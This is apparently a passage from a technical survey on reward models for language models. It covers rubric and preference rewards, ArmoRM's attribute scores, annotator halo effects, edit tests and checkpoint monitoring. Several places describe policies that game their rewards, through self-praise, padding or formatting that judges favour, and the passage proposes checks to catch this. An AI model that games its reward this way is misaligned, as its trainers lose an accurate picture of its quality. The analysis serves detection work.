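| Training reward | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
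| Unaltered judge | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself was the worst at following instructions but scored highest on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparison judge may reward the same patterns that the policy learned to exploit. The Arena-Hard scores are all low and close together, so the result could also be due to chance.

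None of these studies trained a policy on a rubric reward and an overall preference score together. C2 comes closest, since its judge falls back on an ordinary comparison when it rejects the rubric. This fallback helped with poor rubrics. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the Qwen3 version of C2, and from 73% to 52% for a judge that always followed the rubric. But C2 learned to reject rubrics that lead to the wrong choice between two existing answers. A rubric can rank those answers correctly and still reward padding once a policy is optimised against it, and Kawabata and Sugawara did not test for that.

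A direct test would train four policies from the same instruction-tuned model with the same verifier:

| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Weighted criteria only |
| Preference | Score from a reward model trained on comparisons |
| Both | Sum of the two, after giving them equal spread within each group of answers |
| Better rubric | Weighted criteria, with a third of the weight on errors, irrelevance and padding |

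The last policy is necessary because better criteria might fix the problem without any preference data. People should then compare the four policies' answers without seeing the rubrics, while a separate panel checks the answers against the criteria. If the policy trained on both rewards wins more of those comparisons than the policy trained on the better rubric, and meets as many of the original criteria, the preference score is worth keeping in the reward.

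Until someone runs that test, it is safer to use comparisons to monitor training. Every 50 steps or so, a developer can have people or a judge from another model family compare the policy's answers with the starting model's on a few hundred held-out prompts, without using the rubric. If the policy's win rate falls while its rubric score rises, the developer should stop training and read the answers to find what the rubric left out.

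## Checking what the attribute scores explain

Suppose a policy has started to write long answers, and the developer wants to know why the reward model likes them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example of what ArmoRM should make possible: the developer sees that an answer earned 40% of its reward for helpfulness and 60% for length, and changes the weights. Printing attribute scores next to a reward isn't enough for that. The scores explain the reward only if they pass three tests:

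| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Formula | Is the final reward a known function of the attribute scores? |
| Separation | Do the heads measure different things, or does one impression of quality drive them all? |
| Edit | If someone changes an answer on one attribute, does only that head's score move? |

### Computing the reward from the scores

ArmoRM passes the formula test because its reward is a weighted sum of corrected attribute scores. But the weights change with the prompt, so the explanation has to include them. For an algebra question, the weights might be 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for safety. An answer with corrected scores of 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for safety would then get a reward of 0.76. For a question about explosives, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the same scores would give a reward of 0.48.

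The gating network's weights can also be misleading on their own. Suppose it gives correctness and helpfulness weights of 0.5 each and verbosity a weight of zero, and the length correction subtracts half the verbosity score from each attribute score. Every extra point of verbosity lowers the reward by half a point, even though its listed weight is zero.

Percentages such as 40% and 60% are even less reliable, because they depend on where each rating scale starts. With equal weights, scores of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for length give that split. If the helpfulness scale ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the split would be 70% and 30%, though every ranking would stay the same. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. If a second answer scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for length, the first leads by 0.25, and length accounts for 0.2 of that lead on either helpfulness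 scale.

SMORM's overall head fails the test because it doesn't use the attribute scores. If the feature vector has 4,096 numbers and there are five attribute heads, the features can change in at least 4,091 independent directions without changing any attribute score. These changes can still affect the overall score unless the overall head's weights happen to be a linear combination of the attribute heads' weights.

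To estimate how much of the overall score the attributes leave unexplained, a developer can predict that score from the attribute scores on held-out answers, comparing only answers to the same prompt. If the attributes account for 70% of the variation, a policy can still raise its reward through the other 30%. Using the mean of SMORM's attribute heads as the reward would pass the formula test without reducing accuracy with Mistral 7B.

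Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what their names say. A concept bottleneck model is a network whose output depends only on named scores, and *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies the idea to reward models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the known weakness of such models, leakage, where a score carries information other than the concept it is named after. For example, if the comparison loss can change the correctness head, the head may learn to give long correct answers 3.2 and short ones 3.0. The reward then favours length, but the breakdown shows the difference as correctness. ArmoRM limits this by fitting the heads to ratings and freezing them before it learns the weights.

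### What a fixed scale offers

Developers can use regression scores to filter answers even if the scores explain nothing. The scores from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' regression model mostly fall within the label range of 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Their best comparison model gives scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which have no such cut-off.

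Scores that stay within the rating range are only weak evidence of calibration, since a head that gives every answer the same score can also stay within it. In HelpSteer2, coherence ratings average 3.64 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so a head that always outputs 3.64 has a mean squared error of only 0.42, even though it can't distinguish more coherent answers from less coherent ones. A better check is to group held-out answers by predicted score and compare each group's average human rating with its predicted score. If people give an average of 2.4 to answers predicted at about 3, the cut-off needs to be higher. The developer should repeat the check on the policy's answers after training, because they may differ from the answers used to train the head.

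### How far attributes overlap

The separation test starts with the labels, because heads can't be expected to separate what annotators did not. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, the paper that introduced the dataset, give each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and the agreement between annotators after filtering, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Annotator agreement |
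|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Verbosity and complexity are clearly different from helpfulness. Correctness is hardly distinct from it, since helpfulness ratings account for 89% of the variance in correctness ratings. Coherence ratings vary little because nearly all the answers were coherent, so their lower correlation with helpfulness is weak evidence that coherence is a separate quality.

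Correct answers may tend to be more helpful. In the older HelpSteer data, correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.853, and Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that facts matter more to helpfulness once every answer is coherent. The correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression influences each rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, warns that a high correlation alone is not evidence of a halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways.

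The agreement figures allow a rough check. Helpfulness has an agreement of 0.791, about the same as correctness. If single annotators agree at that level, the averages of two separate groups of three should correlate at about

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were unrelated, that would also be the highest correlation to expect between the two average scores, even if the attributes were identical. The actual correlation is 0.943. The gap is small and the formula is an approximation, but the result suggests that when annotators misjudged an answer, they tended to misjudge it on both attributes.

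Replacing people with language models doesn't obviously make the halo effect worse. The essay audit measured the halo left after allowing for real differences between essays. On one set of essays, the median for the models was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. However, the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the statistical model on people alone, so the measure is too unstable to compare across studies. A simple precaution is to collect each attribute separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by showing the judge one criterion at a time. With human annotators, different people could rate different attributes.

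Ratings can also correlate with features that no attribute covers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people perceived longer responses as more factual and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. Both associations were small (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.07), but perceived factuality had an even weaker association with a measure of how much information a response contained (0.01). A factuality head trained on such ratings would learn to score longer responses somewhat higher.

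### What correlated attributes do to a model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much overlap matters. The truthfulness and instruction-following ratings in UltraFeedback have a correlation of 0.63. They built training sets in which it ranged from 0 to 0.9 and labelled each pair with a reward that was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following. They then trained ordinary comparison models and tested them on new pairs, some with the same correlation as in training and some with a negative one:

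| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on familiar data, so an ordinary held-out test would barely show the problem. It fell by almost 7 points when truthful answers tended to follow instructions badly and untruthful ones tended to follow them well. A policy under optimisation could well produce such answers, for instance by following every instruction but inventing facts. These models had a single score, but an attribute head can take the same shortcut, because predicting one attribute from the other adds little error while the two are correlated.

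The prompts can cause a similar confusion. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair had both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. When the training set contained only helpfulness labels for ordinary prompts and only harmlessness labels for provocative ones, accuracy on the opposite combinations was below 55%, even with a separate head for each objective. Adding more of those combinations to the training set raised accuracy. Separate heads then did clearly better than a single head given the objective as an input, and penalising features that revealed the objective helped further.

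ArmoRM is at risk of this problem because its 19 attributes come from eight datasets. A safety head trained mostly on dangerous requests may give arbitrary scores to recipes. Rating a few hundred varied prompts on every attribute would show whether it does.

### Directions inside ArmoRM

Someone with access to the weights can also compare attributes inside the network. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, an open-source library for this purpose, to examine ArmoRM and a single-score model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The library can represent a quality as a direction in feature space by averaging the differences between better and worse answers. Nadaf compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

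The cosines between pairs of directions ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork. The library counts a cosine below −0.3 as a conflict, so neither model had any conflicts. No pair was close to a right angle either, which is the angle unrelated qualities would produce.

This suggests that the four directions don't conflict, but it is less evidence that they are distinct, since the pair at 0.954 point almost the same way. But if every direction runs from worse answers to better ones, we should expect them to share a component of general quality. The four directions are also not ArmoRM's 19 heads, which the library can compare directly, but Nadaf doesn't report that comparison.

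Even the cosine between two heads' weights wouldn't show how strongly their scores are correlated. Suppose one head uses only feature 1 and another only feature 2. Their weights have a cosine of 0, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.9 across answers, so do the two scores. A better separation test is to correlate the scores themselves, on several answers to each prompt, and compare the result with the correlation between the human ratings. If correctness and verbosity correlate at 0.5 in the scores and 0.1 in the ratings, the scores separate the two attributes less than the annotators' ratings do.

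### Changing one attribute at a time

Nadaf's main result shows why the edit test is needed even when a formula is exact. With a linear reward head, the reward can be split exactly into contributions from each layer. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of patching, which replaces one component's activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected answer. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last feed-forward layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but patching it barely changed the reward, while patching the first feed-forward layer changed it by 30.3 points.

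Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. These averages cover only three pairs per model, and large effects are expected in early layers because patching them replaces much of the information about what the answer says. Still, although the contributions add up exactly to the reward, they poorly predicted the effect of changing a component.

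The same caution applies to another of Nadaf's findings, that ArmoRM uses different components for different qualities. Between pairs of qualities, the ten components that contributed most overlapped by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM and by 82% to 100% in Skywork. These figures are based on contributions, not patching effects, so they don't show that disabling the components for safety would leave correctness unchanged.

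To run the edit test on answers, a developer changes one attribute and records every head. The results might look like this:

| Edit | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a correct date with a wrong one | −1.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Add two sentences of padding | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The drop in helpfulness after the first edit is reasonable, since a wrong date makes an answer less useful. But correctness should not have risen after the second edit, because padding adds no facts. Requiring only one head's score to change is therefore too strict for attributes that depend on each other, and the most informative edits are those that should leave a particular attribute unchanged.

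Language models can write the edits, but they rarely change only what they are told to. A model asked to lengthen an answer may also fix its grammar. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite that reverses the first. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 for correctness, the lengthened version scores 2.6, and shortening that version again brings the score to 2.5. Comparing the original with the lengthened version suggests that length adds 0.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which both include the model's incidental changes, gives an estimate of 0.1.

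High agreement with human labels can't replace this test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that rules that ignored the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Nadaf's library includes a simple version of the edit test, with pairs that differ in length, confidence, formatting, flattery or repetition. ArmoRM gave higher rewards to the more confident and the more formatted versions, while Skywork gave them lower rewards. Each result is based on two pairs, and Nadaf recommends at least 30. The test also records only the final reward, so it can't show whether formatting raised ArmoRM's helpfulness score, its correctness score or both.

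If a head fails, the developer can train on some of the edits and test on the rest. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewrites that worsen one attribute and are meant to leave the others unchanged. *BiasReducer* (2026) finds a direction in the features that varies with an unwanted attribute and reduces the reward head's dependence on it, without changing the backbone. The method keeps the loss in preference accuracy within a fixed limit.

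### Attributes measured outside the network

Another option is to compute some attributes without a learned head. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave comparison models four extra inputs for each answer in HH-RLHF: its length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. For their best model, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. (ROC-AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of preferred from rejected answers.)

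A length counter passes its own edit test because its output depends only on length, but the reward as a whole still fails the formula test. The reward is the sum of a score for the text, a weighted sum of the four features, and interaction terms between the features and the text. Cutting a paragraph changes all three, so the weight on length doesn't equal the effect of shortening an answer on the reward.

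When Oprea and Bâra added the features one at a time, toxicity raised the ROC-AUC by 0.06, similarity by 0.05, length by 0.03 and refusal by 0.02. All four together added 0.10, less than the 0.16 sum of the separate gains, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other. The paper instead emphasises that they work better together than alone. The feature names also need checking, because the refusal indicator flagged about 72% of both preferred and rejected answers, which is implausibly high for a dataset with so many ordinary requests.

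Oprea and Bâra also used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a score, on two pairs of answers. One pair responds to a user who says that getting drunk helps. "Alcohol" contributed 0.72 to the score of the preferred answer, which suggests breathing exercises instead, and 0.14 to the score of the rejected one, which expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. The model evidently responds to context and not just to the keyword. But "using" received the same credit as "mindfulness", probably because the method scored the phrase as a unit and split the result. Such breakdowns help a developer guess what affected one answer's score, and the developer can then test that guess by editing the answer. Oprea and Bâra did not test any edits that change a single attribute.

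### Using scores that don't explain the reward

Attribute scores that fail some of these tests can still be useful. For filtering fine-tuning data, a correctness score only has to separate better answers from worse ones at the chosen cut-off. The head can rely partly on helpfulness, as long as helpfulness and correctness are correlated in the data being filtered. Rating 200 kept and 200 discarded answers by hand is enough to see whether the filter works.

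In error analysis, a developer can use the attribute scores to choose which answers to read, for example by sorting held-out answers by the gap between the overall score and the mean attribute score, then reading the 50 largest gaps in each direction. Fitted weights can also point to a flaw in the data. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) trained a preference model for each of several principles and fitted weights to combine them. Only the sycophancy model got a negative weight, which indicates that the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. This reading is fairly safe because sycophancy was only weakly correlated with the other principles. A negative weight on correctness would be hard to interpret if the correctness scores were nearly identical to the helpfulness scores.

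During policy training, a developer can use attribute scores to spot problems by scoring answers to the same 500 prompts at every checkpoint and looking for an attribute that rises while the others don't. Verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.76 in HelpSteer2. If the policy's answers vary by a similar amount, the standard error of a change between two checkpoints is at most about 0.05 points, so a rise of 0.2 in verbosity while correctness stays flat is very unlikely to be noise. Nadaf proposes a similar check, running a fixed set of bias probes during reward model training, but has not tried it.

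An alarm of this kind misses any exploit that raises all the heads together, which is a real risk when they share a backbone. A rising correctness score also doesn't show that the policy knows more. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, a reward that passes the formula test and gives correctness the largest weight. The policy's score on MT-Bench rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect that the training prompts had too few multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, each alarm needs a check from outside the reward model, such as a token count for verbosity and a set of questions with known answers for correctness.
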